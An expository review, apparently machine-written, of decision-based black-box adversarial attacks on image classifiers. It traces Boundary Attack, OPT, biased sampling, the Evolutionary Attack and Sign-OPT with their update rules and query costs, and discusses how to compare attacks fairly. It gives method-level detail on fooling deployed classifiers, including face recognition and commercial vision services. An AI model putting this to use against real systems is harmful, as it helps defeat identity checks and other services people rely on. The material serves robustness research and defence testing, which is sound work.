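# Decision-based black-box adversarial attacks: how the methods developed and when an old baseline can be dropped

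## What a label-only attack is and how two attacks are compared

In a decision-based, or hard-label, attack, the attacker sees only the labels that a machine-learning classifier returns and looks for a small change to an input that makes the label wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers. The attacker submits an image, reads the label, alters the image and resubmits it, often thousands of times, until the altered image looks almost like the original and still gets a wrong label. Researchers build such attacks to learn how easily someone could fool a deployed system and to check whether a proposed defence works.

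An altered input of this sort is called an adversarial example. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, an image-recognition network that might correctly label a picture "tiger cat" but label it "bus" after a slight, specific shift in the pixel values. A shift in a random direction has to be orders of magnitude larger, and plainly visible, to change the label.

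### What the attacker can see

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute its gradient, which shows how the model's error changes with each pixel value, and adjust the pixels accordingly. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the weights but can use three other kinds of attack. A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on a surrogate, a model the attacker owns, because such examples tend to fool other models too. A score-based attack sends inputs to the attacked model and uses the confidence it assigns to each class. A decision-based attack also sends inputs but receives only the top label. A query consists of one input sent and one label returned.

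Brendel and colleagues argued for studying label-only attacks because deployed systems rarely expose scores and building a surrogate model requires knowledge of the training data. They also expected such attacks to work against defences that only hide or scramble gradients. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, cite privacy rules and the limits of mobile hardware as reasons services withhold confidence scores.

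The premise that an attacker sees just the predicted label is only partly right. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, point out that most commercial services return confidence values for a few top labels. A face-recognition tool that reports only "match" or "no match" is a clearer example of label-only access. The label-only setting is probably best treated as a pessimistic assumption about what the attacker sees. Suya and colleagues found that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with full scores succeeded almost every time.

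### The problem in symbols

Treat an image as a list x₀ of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528. The classifier f turns any such list into one of K labels, and y₀ is the correct label, which f returns for x₀. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, and the attacker looks for the x that solves

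minimise ‖x − x₀‖ subject to f(x) ≠ y₀.

A targeted attack has to produce one chosen label t, so the condition becomes f(x) = t.

The quantity ‖x − x₀‖ is the distortion, and its value depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of the change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the maximum norm is the largest change to any single value. Shifting every value of a 224 by 224 color image by 0.01 gives a maximum norm of 0.01 and a Euclidean norm of about 3.9, while shifting one value by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both. An attack can therefore have a small distortion in one norm and a large one in the other, so beating another attack in one norm is little evidence that it would do so in the other.

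Targeted attacks are much harder because the search must reach one particular region of the input space, not just leave the correct one. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) ran their method with and without a target class on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 5,000 queries per image, the median Euclidean distortion was 38.79 for targeted attacks and 2.30 for untargeted ones.

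A query budget is the maximum number of queries an attack may use on one input. Chen and colleagues favored a small budget because services charge for queries, limit their rate, and may treat a stream of near-identical images as fraud. Google's vision service at the time allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 20,000 queries on a single image would have taken at least eleven minutes.

A query budget Q and a distortion limit ε turn the minimisation into a pass-or-fail task. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as successful if it finds an example of the target class with distortion no greater than ε in at most Q queries. The attacker also starts with at least one genuine image of the target class, however different from the original. Brendel and colleagues similarly assumed that the attacker knows at least one change, of any size, that produces the desired error.

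### Why labels are hard to use

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that an image is a "tiger cat" and 3% confident that it is a "bus". A score-based attacker who changes a few pixels and sees the "bus" score rise to 4% learns that the change helped. A decision-based attacker sees only the top label, which is "tiger cat" both before and after the change. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), who introduced the OPT attack in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, explained that with labels alone, the objective the attacker optimises is a step function, flat except for sudden jumps, so estimating its slope from two nearby points gives zero almost everywhere.

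The jumps lie on the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes. Small moves are informative only near that surface. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) says label-only attacks are so hard to optimise because the useful information is confined to this narrow region.

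Most attacks therefore start from an input that is already misclassified and work back towards the original. In the usual routine, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the attacker tries random noise or other images until one gets a wrong label, then searches the line between it and the original for a point close to the boundary. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the direction to shrink the distortion while keeping the label wrong. The run counts as a failure if the budget runs out before the attacker finds an example within the permitted distortion.

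Distances along a line offer a way round the step function. For a direction θ, the boundary distance is

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀,

with "= t" in place of "≠ y₀" for a targeted attack, and with g(θ) infinite if the line never reaches a suitable point. A slight turn of θ usually changes g(θ) only slightly, so g has slopes to follow where f has none. Ray search is the family of attacks that look for the direction with the smallest g(θ).

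Measuring g, however, takes many queries. The attacker uses binary search, starting with a correctly classified point and a wrongly classified point on the same line. Each step queries the midpoint and keeps the half in which the label changes. In HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues stop once the interval has shrunk to d^(−3/2) of its starting length for the Euclidean norm, or d^(−2) for the maximum norm. This takes 26 and 35 queries respectively for a 224 by 224 colour image, and 18 and 24 for a 32 by 32 image. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, likewise report tens of queries for each value of g. Comparing two directions by measuring both from scratch can therefore take about fifty queries.

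Binary search may not find the nearest crossing, because a line can leave the correct region, re-enter it and leave again. For OPT, Cheng and colleagues first move outwards from the original image in small equal steps until the label changes, then run a binary search within the last step. This can still miss a misclassified region thinner than one step. Later directions differ little from earlier ones, so for these the method starts at the previous distance, moves in or out by 1% at a time until the label flips, and searches within that short interval.

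### Two scores, two rankings

To compare attacks, researchers run them on the same images against the same model. They either fix the query budget and report the mean or median distortion reached, or also fix a distortion limit and report the attack success rate, which is the share of images on which the attack got under the limit within the budget. Chen and colleagues plot both, with median distortion against queries and success rate against the distortion limit. In Sign-OPT, Cheng and colleagues preferred median distortion because a label-only attack has a valid adversarial example from the start, so there is a distortion to report whenever the attacker stops.

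The two scores can rank a pair of attacks differently. Here are two invented attacks, each run on five images with the same budget:

| | Distortions reached | Mean | Median | Success, limit 3 | Success, limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1, 1, 1, 8, 9 | 4 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Attack B | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 20 | 6 | 2.5 | 80% | 0% |

A has the lower mean and the lower median, yet B succeeds more often at a limit of 3. At a limit of 2, A succeeds more often. A success rate doesn't measure how far each image falls from the limit, while a mean can be dominated by a few images that are hard to attack.

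Published results contain the same reversal. In the Sign-OPT experiments of Cheng and colleagues on ImageNet, at 30,000 queries, Boundary Attack (2017) had a mean distortion of 17.40 and a success rate of 16.6%. OPT had 16.77 and 14.0%, and Guessing Smart, a variant of Boundary Attack, had 13.27 and 12.0%. Ranking the three by mean distortion gives the opposite order from ranking them by success rate. Neither order is very reliable, because the sample was 100 images and the highest and lowest success rates differ by fewer than five images.

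Even with 1,000 images, Xu and colleagues found that neither their PARS-OPT nor the earlier Prior-OPT was better on both distortion and success rate against CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. Both attacks used the same two surrogate models. At 4,000 queries, PARS-OPT had a lower mean distortion (12.25 against 12.66) but succeeded on slightly fewer images (65.1% against 65.6%). These gaps are small enough to treat the two attacks as tied at that budget.

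Rankings can also change with the query budget, so a comparison at one budget may not hold at another. When Chen and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Boundary Attack had a median distortion of 31.95 at 5,000 queries, much worse than OPT's 13.91. At 20,000 queries it was better, with 2.71 against OPT's 5.26.

An attack's success rate depends on the distortion limit, which varies between papers. Xu and colleagues set the limit at √(0.001·d), where d is the number of values in the image. This gives about 16.4 for an image of 3×299×299 values and about 12.3 for one of 3×224×224. The limit grows with the image so that the permitted root-mean-square change per value stays at √0.001, or about 0.032, which is about 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. In Sign-OPT, Cheng and colleagues used a limit of 3.0 on ImageNet, which is about 2 steps for a 224×224 image. An attack that reached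 a distortion of 10 on every image of that size would have a success rate of 100% under Xu and colleagues' limit and 0% under Cheng and colleagues' limit.

### Counting queries when some runs fail

Another common measure is the number of queries an attack needs to get under the limit. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) report its mean and median alongside the success rate in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of black-box attacks, and expect a better attack to improve on all three. Query counts are misleading on their own because a failed run has no natural query count.

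Suppose attacks C and D are each run on the same ten images, with a cap of 10,000 queries per image. C succeeds on four images with 500 queries each and fails on six. D succeeds on the same four with 500 queries each and on five more with 4,000 each, and fails on one. D is at least as good as C on every image. But averaged over successful runs only, C needs 500 queries and D about 2,440, because D's average includes the five harder images. The medians, 500 and 4,000, are even more misleading. If failures count as 10,000 queries, the means become 6,200 for C and 3,200 for D, and the medians 10,000 and 4,000. D now looks better, but C's figures mostly reflect the cap that the experimenter chose.

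Failed runs are not rare. Zheng and colleagues count an untargeted run as a failure once it passes 10,000 queries, and their plot of queries per image has a cluster of failed runs at the top. They found that on some images every attack failed or needed very many queries, apparently because those images lie far from the decision boundary. Their plot also leaves out images for which an attack never found a starting point, so even a plot of single runs can omit some failures.

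### What a baseline is for

A baseline is an earlier attack that researchers run beside a new one to measure the gain. It is useful only if both attacks have the same kind of access, as Suya and colleagues showed with two score-based attacks. ODS-RGF, which draws on surrogate models, needed 1,242 queries on average. It had been compared with Square Attack, which used no surrogates and needed 2,317. When Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same surrogates, it needed 117.

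People who design defences also use old attacks to test their work. A defended model may withstand an attack because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Brendel and colleagues blamed confusion between the two for premature claims of robustness. Chen and colleagues offered HopSkipJump as a simple first test for new defences, since it needs no details of the model.

Each further baseline takes computing time, so researchers can't compare a new attack with every earlier one. Xu and colleagues compared their method with 13 others, but not with Boundary Attack or OPT. Whether such an omission is justified depends on the purpose of the comparison. For measuring progress, an old attack adds little once a baseline still in use has beaten it with the same access, norm, goal and budget, in enough separate experiments to rule out a lucky sample or a poor implementation. This reasoning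 is indirect, because it infers that the new attack beats the old one from the new attack's win over the retained baseline and that baseline's earlier win over the old attack. The inference can fail if the two wins come from different budgets, as the reversal between Boundary Attack and OPT suggests. Someone testing a defence needs stronger grounds for dropping an old attack, because the defence might disrupt the step that makes the stronger attack fast without affecting a cruder one.

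## 2017–2018: Boundary Attack and OPT

Label-only attacks existed before 2017, but only for simpler classifiers. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) describes a search that finds near-minimal changes using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the number of input dimensions. It works on classifiers that divide inputs into two sets, one of them convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. Deep networks don't guarantee a convex set. In December 2017, Brendel and colleagues presented Boundary Attack as the first effective label-only attack on deep networks that classify natural images. Cheng and colleagues introduced OPT in July 2018 and tested it against Boundary Attack.

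### Boundary Attack: a random walk

To find a starting image for an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues draw every pixel value at random from the full range and redraw until the label is wrong. For a targeted attack, they start from any image that the model assigns to the target class. If the current image lies at distance D from the original, each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a random Gaussian number for each pixel value and scale the whole set of changes to length δD, where δ is a small fraction.
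2. Add these changes to the current image, then project the result back onto the sphere of radius D around the original. The image has moved sideways, at a constant distance.
3. Move a small fraction ε of the way towards the original, so that the distance becomes (1 − ε)D.
4. Query the model. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

Moving an image on the boundary straight towards the original usually restores its correct label. Moving it sideways first can take it slightly into the misclassified region, which leaves room for a step towards the original.

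The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. To set δ, it checks how often the sideways move alone keeps the label wrong. If the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, about half of random sideways moves should do so. The attack reduces δ if the share is much lower, which means δ is too large, and increases it if the share is near or above half. It likewise reduces ε when too many inward steps fail and increases it when too many succeed. The boundary tends to look flatter as the image nears the original, so ε has to shrink, and the attack has converged once ε approaches zero. Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* documents the reference implementation, in which both step sizes start at 1% and change by a factor of 1.5.

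If every move succeeded and cut the distance by 1%, about 460 queries would reduce it a hundredfold. Real runs need far more because many moves fail and ε keeps shrinking. Random directions are also inefficient because, for an image with 150,528 values, a random direction typically has only about 1/388 (1/√150,528) of its length along any one useful direction.

### What the walk achieved

Brendel and colleagues compared Boundary Attack with three attacks that use the model's gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel along a single direction derived from the gradient. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest class boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a slower, iterative optimisation. They scored each attack by the mean squared change per pixel value, taking the median across images. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten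 digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 250 from ImageNet.

On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, Boundary Attack scored 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini–Wagner and 10 × 10⁻⁷ for FGSM. Boundary Attack had the lowest score of the four on CIFAR-10 and the second lowest on MNIST and on all three ImageNet networks. It did slightly worse in targeted attacks, where it was compared only with Carlini–Wagner. On VGG-19, Boundary Attack scored 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ and Carlini–Wagner 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, so Boundary Attack's Euclidean distortion was about 1.3 times as large.

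These are strong results for an attack that uses only labels, though the comparison may have made it look stronger than it was. Cheng et al. pointed out that Brendel et al. ran Carlini–Wagner with one fixed value of its main parameter, and that searching for the best value for each image would have given smaller distortions.

Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge on ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images. Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 forward passes, each equivalent to one query, and as many gradient computations. DeepFool needed 7 forward passes and 37 gradient computations. However, Boundary Attack produces a convincing image long before it converges. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started with a photograph of a Dalmatian and gradually changed it to resemble one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see a cat and no trace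 of the dog, while the model still classified the image as a Dalmatian. Random variation between runs seems to have had little effect on the final distortion, since ten runs on one image ended at two different solutions with similar distortions.

The same paper tested the argument that label-only attacks get past defences that only hide the gradient. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened output probabilities of another. In normal use, the resulting network's probabilities saturate at 0 and 1, and the gradient that FGSM relies on vanishes. FGSM failed on distilled networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while Boundary Attack still worked. Its score rose from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues concluded that distillation does not significantly increase robustness, which is a little strong for CIFAR-10, where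 the Euclidean distortion grew by about half. The result is a reason to test defences with some label-only attack. It is weaker evidence for keeping Boundary Attack, since other label-only methods don't use the model's gradient either.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for recognising more than 500 brands and the other for more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack did not use them. For a few images, the mean squared change was as small as on ImageNet, around 10⁻⁷. For most, it was 10⁻³ to 10⁻², or a typical change of 3% to 10% of the full range per pixel value, and some of these images had slightly visible noise. The test showed that the attack could work on a deployed service, but it covered only a handful of images.

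### OPT: a search over directions

Cheng and colleagues replaced the walk with ray search, which looks for the direction θ with the smallest boundary distance g(θ). Once they have a good direction θ* from the original image x₀, the adversarial example is

x* = x₀ + g(θ*) θ*/‖θ*‖.

The label changes abruptly at the boundary, but g measures the distance to the boundary, which can vary smoothly with direction. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional classifier that returns 1 when x₁² + x₂² ≥ 0.4 and 0 otherwise. From the centre of the circle, g is √0.4, or about 0.63, in every direction. From any other point inside the circle, g varies smoothly with direction.

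The function g can be discontinuous where a line from the original only grazes a misclassified region. Suppose the misclassified points are those in a disc of radius 1, centred 3 units from the original, and all points more than 10 units away. A line within about 19.5° of the direction to the disc's centre hits the disc. Just beyond that angle the line misses it, and g jumps from 2.83 to 10. Cheng and colleagues therefore call g "usually continuous".

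Measuring g takes several queries even when the answer is close to a known value. Suppose the previous distance was 4.00, and the image at that distance in a slightly different direction still gets its correct label. OPT moves out by 1%, to 4.04, and finds a wrong label. Halving the interval nine times then locates the boundary to within 0.0001, for a total of 11 queries.

To find out which way to turn θ, OPT draws a random Gaussian vector u and computes

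ĝ = [(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] · u,

with β = 0.005. The fraction estimates how steeply g rises along u. Multiplying it by u gives a vector that points along u if g rises that way and against u if g falls. For small β the fraction is close to u·∇g, where ∇g is the gradient of g. The average of (u·∇g)u over all Gaussian vectors is exactly ∇g, so the estimates are right on average.

A single estimate is very noisy, so Cheng and colleagues average 20 of them. The average still matches the direction of the true gradient only loosely. If g is smooth, the cosine of the angle between them is roughly √(20/(d + 21)), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The cosine is about 0.16 for an MNIST image, with d = 784, and about 0.01 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

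Using more directions improves the estimate, but the gains soon become small relative to the extra queries. In the 2019 conference version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues tested several settings on MNIST. One direction per step gave a mean distortion of 2.05 after 9,820 queries, five gave 1.055 after 59,901, and the standard 20 gave 1.011 after 126,486. Going from five to 20 therefore about doubled the queries and reduced distortion by about 4%.

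OPT then updates the direction to θ − ηĝ. A backtracking line search chooses the step size η by trying a step, measuring g in the new direction and shortening the step if the result is poor. This avoids tuning η by hand, but each trial requires another measurement of g. With 20 directions at about 11 queries each, one update takes more than 200 queries before the line search begins. The conference version also improves the starting direction by drawing 100 random directions and keeping the one with the smallest g.

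### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Boundary Attack was published without a proof of how fast it converges. For OPT, Cheng and colleagues prove that at most on the order of d/δ² iterations are needed to bring the expected squared length of ∇g, averaged over the run, down to δ² or less. Here d is the number of pixel values and δ is a target for the slope of g, unrelated to Boundary Attack's step size.

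The proof needs four conditions:

- The gradient of g is Lipschitz-continuous with some constant L, so a small change in θ changes the gradient by at most L times as much.
- The smallest value of g is finite.
- β is no greater than δ/(dL).
- The error in each measurement of g is at most of order βδ².

The last condition takes few queries to satisfy, because each extra halving in the binary search doubles the precision. If g is Lipschitz-continuous but its gradient is not, the bound weakens to order d²/δ³.

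The theorem gives only a limited guarantee for actual attacks. A point where g is flat need not be its minimum, so the attack may stop at a distortion well above the smallest possible. The theorem also bounds the number of iterations rather than queries, and each iteration takes hundreds of queries. Finally, the experiments used β = 0.005 throughout. For an image with 150,528 values, this meets the condition on β only if L is below δ/753, which would require a remarkably smooth g. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether OPT beats Boundary Attack in practice.

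### The 2018 comparison

Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 100 random images from each dataset. They used the Foolbox implementation of Boundary Attack with its default parameters. They varied the stopping conditions of both attacks to get results at different query counts. Each entry below gives the mean Euclidean distortion and mean number of queries. Carlini–Wagner, which has full access to the model, serves as a reference.

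| | Boundary Attack | OPT | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.122 at 60,293<br>1.109 at 143,357 | 1.188 at 22,940<br>1.049 at 51,683<br>1.011 at 126,486 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.158 at 123,879<br>0.150 at 220,144 | 0.205 at 40,941<br>0.163 at 77,327<br>0.145 at 133,662 | 0.101 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 5.98 at 123,407<br>3.77 at 260,797 | 6.98 at 71,100<br>4.71 at 127,086<br>3.11 at 237,342 | 1.94 |

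The paper concludes that OPT reaches similar or smaller distortion with 3–4 times fewer queries. One way to check this is to interpolate linearly between OPT's neighbouring results to estimate how many queries it needed to match each distortion that Boundary Attack reached.

| | Distortion to match | Boundary Attack queries | OPT queries (estimated) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.122 | 60,293 | 36,500 | 1.6 |
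| MNIST | 1.109 | 143,357 | 39,300 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.158 | 123,879 | 93,500 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.150 | 220,144 | 117,500 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet | 5.98 | 123,407 | 95,800 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | 3.77 | 260,797 | 191,800 | 1.4 |

Only one of the six ratios falls between 3 and 4. It comes from a stage when Boundary Attack had almost stopped improving on MNIST, and its last 83,000 queries reduced the distortion by about 1%. Straight lines probably understate OPT's lead a little, since distortion usually falls fastest early on, but hardly enough to raise a ratio of 1.4 to 3. The conference version repeats the 3–4 figure in its conclusion, although Cheng and colleagues also say that a plot of distortion against queries shows a nearly twofold speedup.

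On ImageNet, OPT improved on Boundary Attack more clearly in distortion than in queries. At about 125,000 queries, its mean distortion was 21% lower. In the conference version, OPT's median distortion was 2.07 after 246,755 queries, while Boundary Attack's was 2.79 after 261,258. On CIFAR-10 the medians were almost equal, 0.134 and 0.136, but OPT used a third fewer queries.

The targeted results were mixed. On MNIST, OPT reached a distortion of 1.85 after 46,248 queries, while Boundary Attack took 192,018, just over four times as many, to reach 1.87. On CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack had the lower distortion both at about 141,000 queries (0.221 against OPT's 0.237) and at the end. Cheng and colleagues reported no targeted comparison between the two on ImageNet.

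The conference version added two experiments on OPT. To compare it with random search, Cheng and colleagues tried 480,000 random directions on each ImageNet image, and none gave a distortion as low as OPT's mean of 3.11. They also adapted OPT to the maximum norm and ran targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images against Limited attack, an earlier label-only method that uses repeated queries to estimate the missing scores. With a distortion limit of 0.15 and at most a million queries, OPT succeeded on 90% of images and Limited attack on 50%. At a limit of 0.30 both always succeeded, but OPT needed 167,080 queries on average and Limited attack 436,561. A change of 0.30 is nearly a third of the full pixel range, so that looser test is weak evidence about imperceptible attacks.

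OPT's ImageNet lead looked smaller still in a later rerun for the Sign-OPT paper, in which Cheng and colleagues gave both attacks 160,000 queries on ResNet-50. OPT had the lower mean distortion (4.27 against 4.62), but Boundary Attack brought more images below a distortion of 3.0 (41.6% against 34.0%). OPT had a clear lead on small images with small query budgets. After 12,000 queries on CIFAR-10, its mean distortion was 0.33, compared with 0.78 for Boundary Attack. Both comparisons come from a team that included OPT's developers. In the independent HopSkipJump experiments, Boundary Attack was ahead on ImageNet at 20,000 queries. This evidence would have justified dropping Boundary Attack from tests on small images with small budgets, but not from ImageNet comparisons.

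The ImageNet distortions are also hard to compare across papers. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, the Carlini–Wagner score that Brendel and colleagues reported for ResNet-50 corresponds to a Euclidean distortion of about 0.18, assuming 224 by 224 images. Cheng and colleagues reported 1.94 for the same attack and architecture. One figure is a median and the other a mean, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. Differences in image preprocessing or attack settings may also contribute. To compare a new attack with an older one, researchers therefore have to run both under the same conditions rather than copy the distortion from the older paper.

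### Attacking decision trees

OPT also works on models that have no useful gradient, such as gradient-boosted decision trees. These models add up the outputs of many trees, each of which compares one feature at a time with a threshold. The total is constant inside each box that the thresholds mark out and jumps between boxes, so the decision boundary consists of flat faces that meet at corners. The distance g can still be continuous there, but its slope changes abruptly at a corner, so the theorem's smoothness condition fails.

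Cheng and colleagues trained one such model with 100 trees on MNIST, where it had 98.09% accuracy, and another with 255 trees on HIGGS, a two-class particle physics dataset. On MNIST, OPT reached a mean distortion of 0.611 after 5,125 queries and 0.551 after 32,230. On HIGGS, it reached 0.346 after 4,229 queries and 0.170 after 29,598. The MNIST distortions are roughly half of those OPT achieved on the neural network, which suggests the tree model was easier to attack.

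Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph had already shown that boosted trees are vulnerable in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), although Cheng and colleagues described their own result as the first evidence. Kantchelian and colleagues used integer programming and full access to the model to find the smallest change that fools a tree ensemble. On a digit-recognition task, tree ensembles were the most fragile of the models they tested, which included a three-layer neural network. OPT's contribution was to show that an attacker could fool boosted trees with labels alone. Since Cheng and colleagues ran no other attack on the trees, their results don't show whether Boundary Attack would have done worse.

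On tree ensembles, label-only attacks can also find adversarial changes much larger than the smallest possible one. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) tested Sign-OPT, which minimises the same g as OPT. On boosted trees for MNIST, its mean distortion was 1.20, about 28 times the true minimum, which averaged 0.043. On a small breast-cancer dataset, Sign-OPT averaged 0.310, close to the true minimum of 0.280.

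Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the jagged boundary. To reach a better point on the boundary, an attack may first have to go around a corner that lies further from the original. An attack that looks only for nearby improvements gets stuck before the corner. Their method, which uses the tree structure to jump from box to box, reached 0.072 on the same MNIST model. An exact or tree-specific attack is therefore a better choice for anyone who has the model, because a label-only result can make a fragile tree ensemble look robust. OPT stayed in use for tree models even after image researchers had faster options. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023) includes it, alongside Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, among the attacks it considers.

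### Where the queries go

Boundary Attack uses each label to accept or reject one move and to adjust two step sizes. It keeps no record of which directions failed, so it can keep sampling similar ones. Brendel and colleagues suggested using recent successes and failures to choose new moves. *Polishing Decision Based Adversarial Noise With a Customized Sampling* (2020) does this by shifting the random draws away from directions with many past failures, and reports smaller median distortions than other label-only attacks. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, a newer attack called CISA was the best label-only method.

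OPT uses the results from all 20 directions, but it runs a binary search for each one. It can't save many queries by measuring g less precisely, because dividing by β = 0.005 multiplies any error by 200. Errors of 0.0001 in the two values of g can therefore change the estimated slope by up to 0.04. Even with exact measurements, the average of 20 random directions would point far from the true gradient. In 2019, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT replaced the binary search for each trial direction with a single query that shows only whether the direction helps.

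## 2019: the methods that displaced the first two

From the end of 2018, researchers improved on Boundary Attack and OPT in two ways. Some kept Boundary Attack's random walk but used more information to choose each move. Others used single labels to estimate which way to move.

### Better guesses for the random walk

Boundary Attack changes every pixel value independently, so each trial move looks like television static. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, kept the walk and biased its random draws towards changes that they expected to work. Their biased Boundary Attack has three biases:

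- **Low frequency.** The attack draws its moves from Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern that computer-graphics artists use for textures. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours, and many defences filter out fine-grained noise.
- **Regional mask.** The attack multiplies each move by the pixel-by-pixel difference between the current image and the original. Regions that already match the original then barely change.
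- **Surrogate gradient.** The attack computes a gradient on a surrogate model, removes the part that points along the line to the original, and adds the rest to the random move with a weight of up to about a half. A misleading surrogate slows the search but doesn't stop it.

Brunner and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against Inception-v3, with 15,000 queries per image. An attack succeeded if the Euclidean distortion fell below 25.89, which for a 299 by 299 image is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 5% of its full range. Boundary Attack succeeded on 33% of images. Adding only the low-frequency bias raised this to 57%, only the mask to 44%, and only the surrogate to 38%. All three together reached 85%, but the low-frequency bias and mask reached 80% without the surrogate, so most of the gain did not require a surrogate model.

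The surrogate helped more in a 2018 competition that gave attackers 1,000 queries per image against the five strongest defended models. Boundary Attack's median distortion was 20.2. Low-frequency noise cut it to 15.1, and adding surrogate gradients cut it to 9.5.

The Evolutionary Attack adapts its random draws as it runs. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, borrowed the idea from evolution strategies, a family of optimisation methods that mutate a solution and keep the better version. Their attack gives each coordinate i of the search space its own variance cᵢ. A round goes as follows:

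1. Draw a random vector z with these variances. Keep 5% of its coordinates, favouring those with high variance, and set the others to zero.
2. Enlarge z from 45 by 45 pixels to the size of the image by interpolation, and add a small step towards the original.
3. Query the result. Keep it if the label is still wrong and the image is closer to the original.
4. After a success, update a running record p of successful moves and the variances:

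p ← 0.99p + 0.141z/σ, cᵢ ← 0.999cᵢ + 0.001pᵢ²,

where σ is the overall scale of the draws. Coordinates that keep appearing in successful moves get larger changes later.

In one test, Dong and colleagues used 500 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one person, and altered one photograph in each pair so that the face-recognition model ArcFace would no longer match the two. After 5,000 queries, the mean squared change per pixel value was 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for their attack, 5.4 × 10⁻³ for OPT and 1.6 × 10⁻² for Boundary Attack. Measured by Euclidean distance, the new attack's distortion was about a sixth of OPT's and a tenth of Boundary Attack's. By 100,000 queries, Boundary Attack had almost caught up, with a mean squared change of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ against the new attack's 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

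The adaptive variances explain little of this lead. Dong and colleagues switched the components on one at a time against another face model, SphereFace, and compared the results at 10,000 queries. Adapting the variances lowered the mean squared change from 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ to only 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Choosing coordinates by their variance lowered it to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. The full attack reached 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, so most of the improvement seems to come from drawing moves at 45 by 45 pixels rather than at the full 112 by 112.

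### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

OPT uses about ten queries to measure g in each trial direction. Sign-OPT, by Cheng and colleagues, replaced that measurement with a single query that shows only whether g rises or falls.

Suppose the attacker already knows g(θ) for the current direction θ and wants to test a slight turn towards a random vector u. The attacker queries the point

x₀ + g(θ) · (θ + εu)/‖θ + εu‖,

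where ε is small. This point is exactly as far from the original as the current adversarial example, but in the turned direction. A wrong label there means that the line has already crossed the boundary, so the boundary is nearer in this direction and g has fallen. A correct label means that the boundary is still further out and g has risen. With g(θ) = 4.00, for example, a wrong label at distance 4.00 shows that the new boundary distance is at most 4.00, though it could be 3.99 or 2. In a targeted attack, the target label plays the part of the wrong label.

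A wrong label shows that the line has crossed the decision boundary, but a correct label doesn't rule this out, because the line may have passed through a thin misclassified region and come out again. This should be rare when the direction changes only slightly.

Sign-OPT repeats the test for Q random vectors and averages them, each with its sign:

ĝ = (1/Q) Σ sign(g(θ + εu_q) − g(θ)) · u_q.

It then updates the direction to θ − ηĝ, chooses the step size η with the same line search as OPT, and runs one binary search to measure g in the new direction. Testing 20 directions takes 20 queries, compared with about 200 for OPT.

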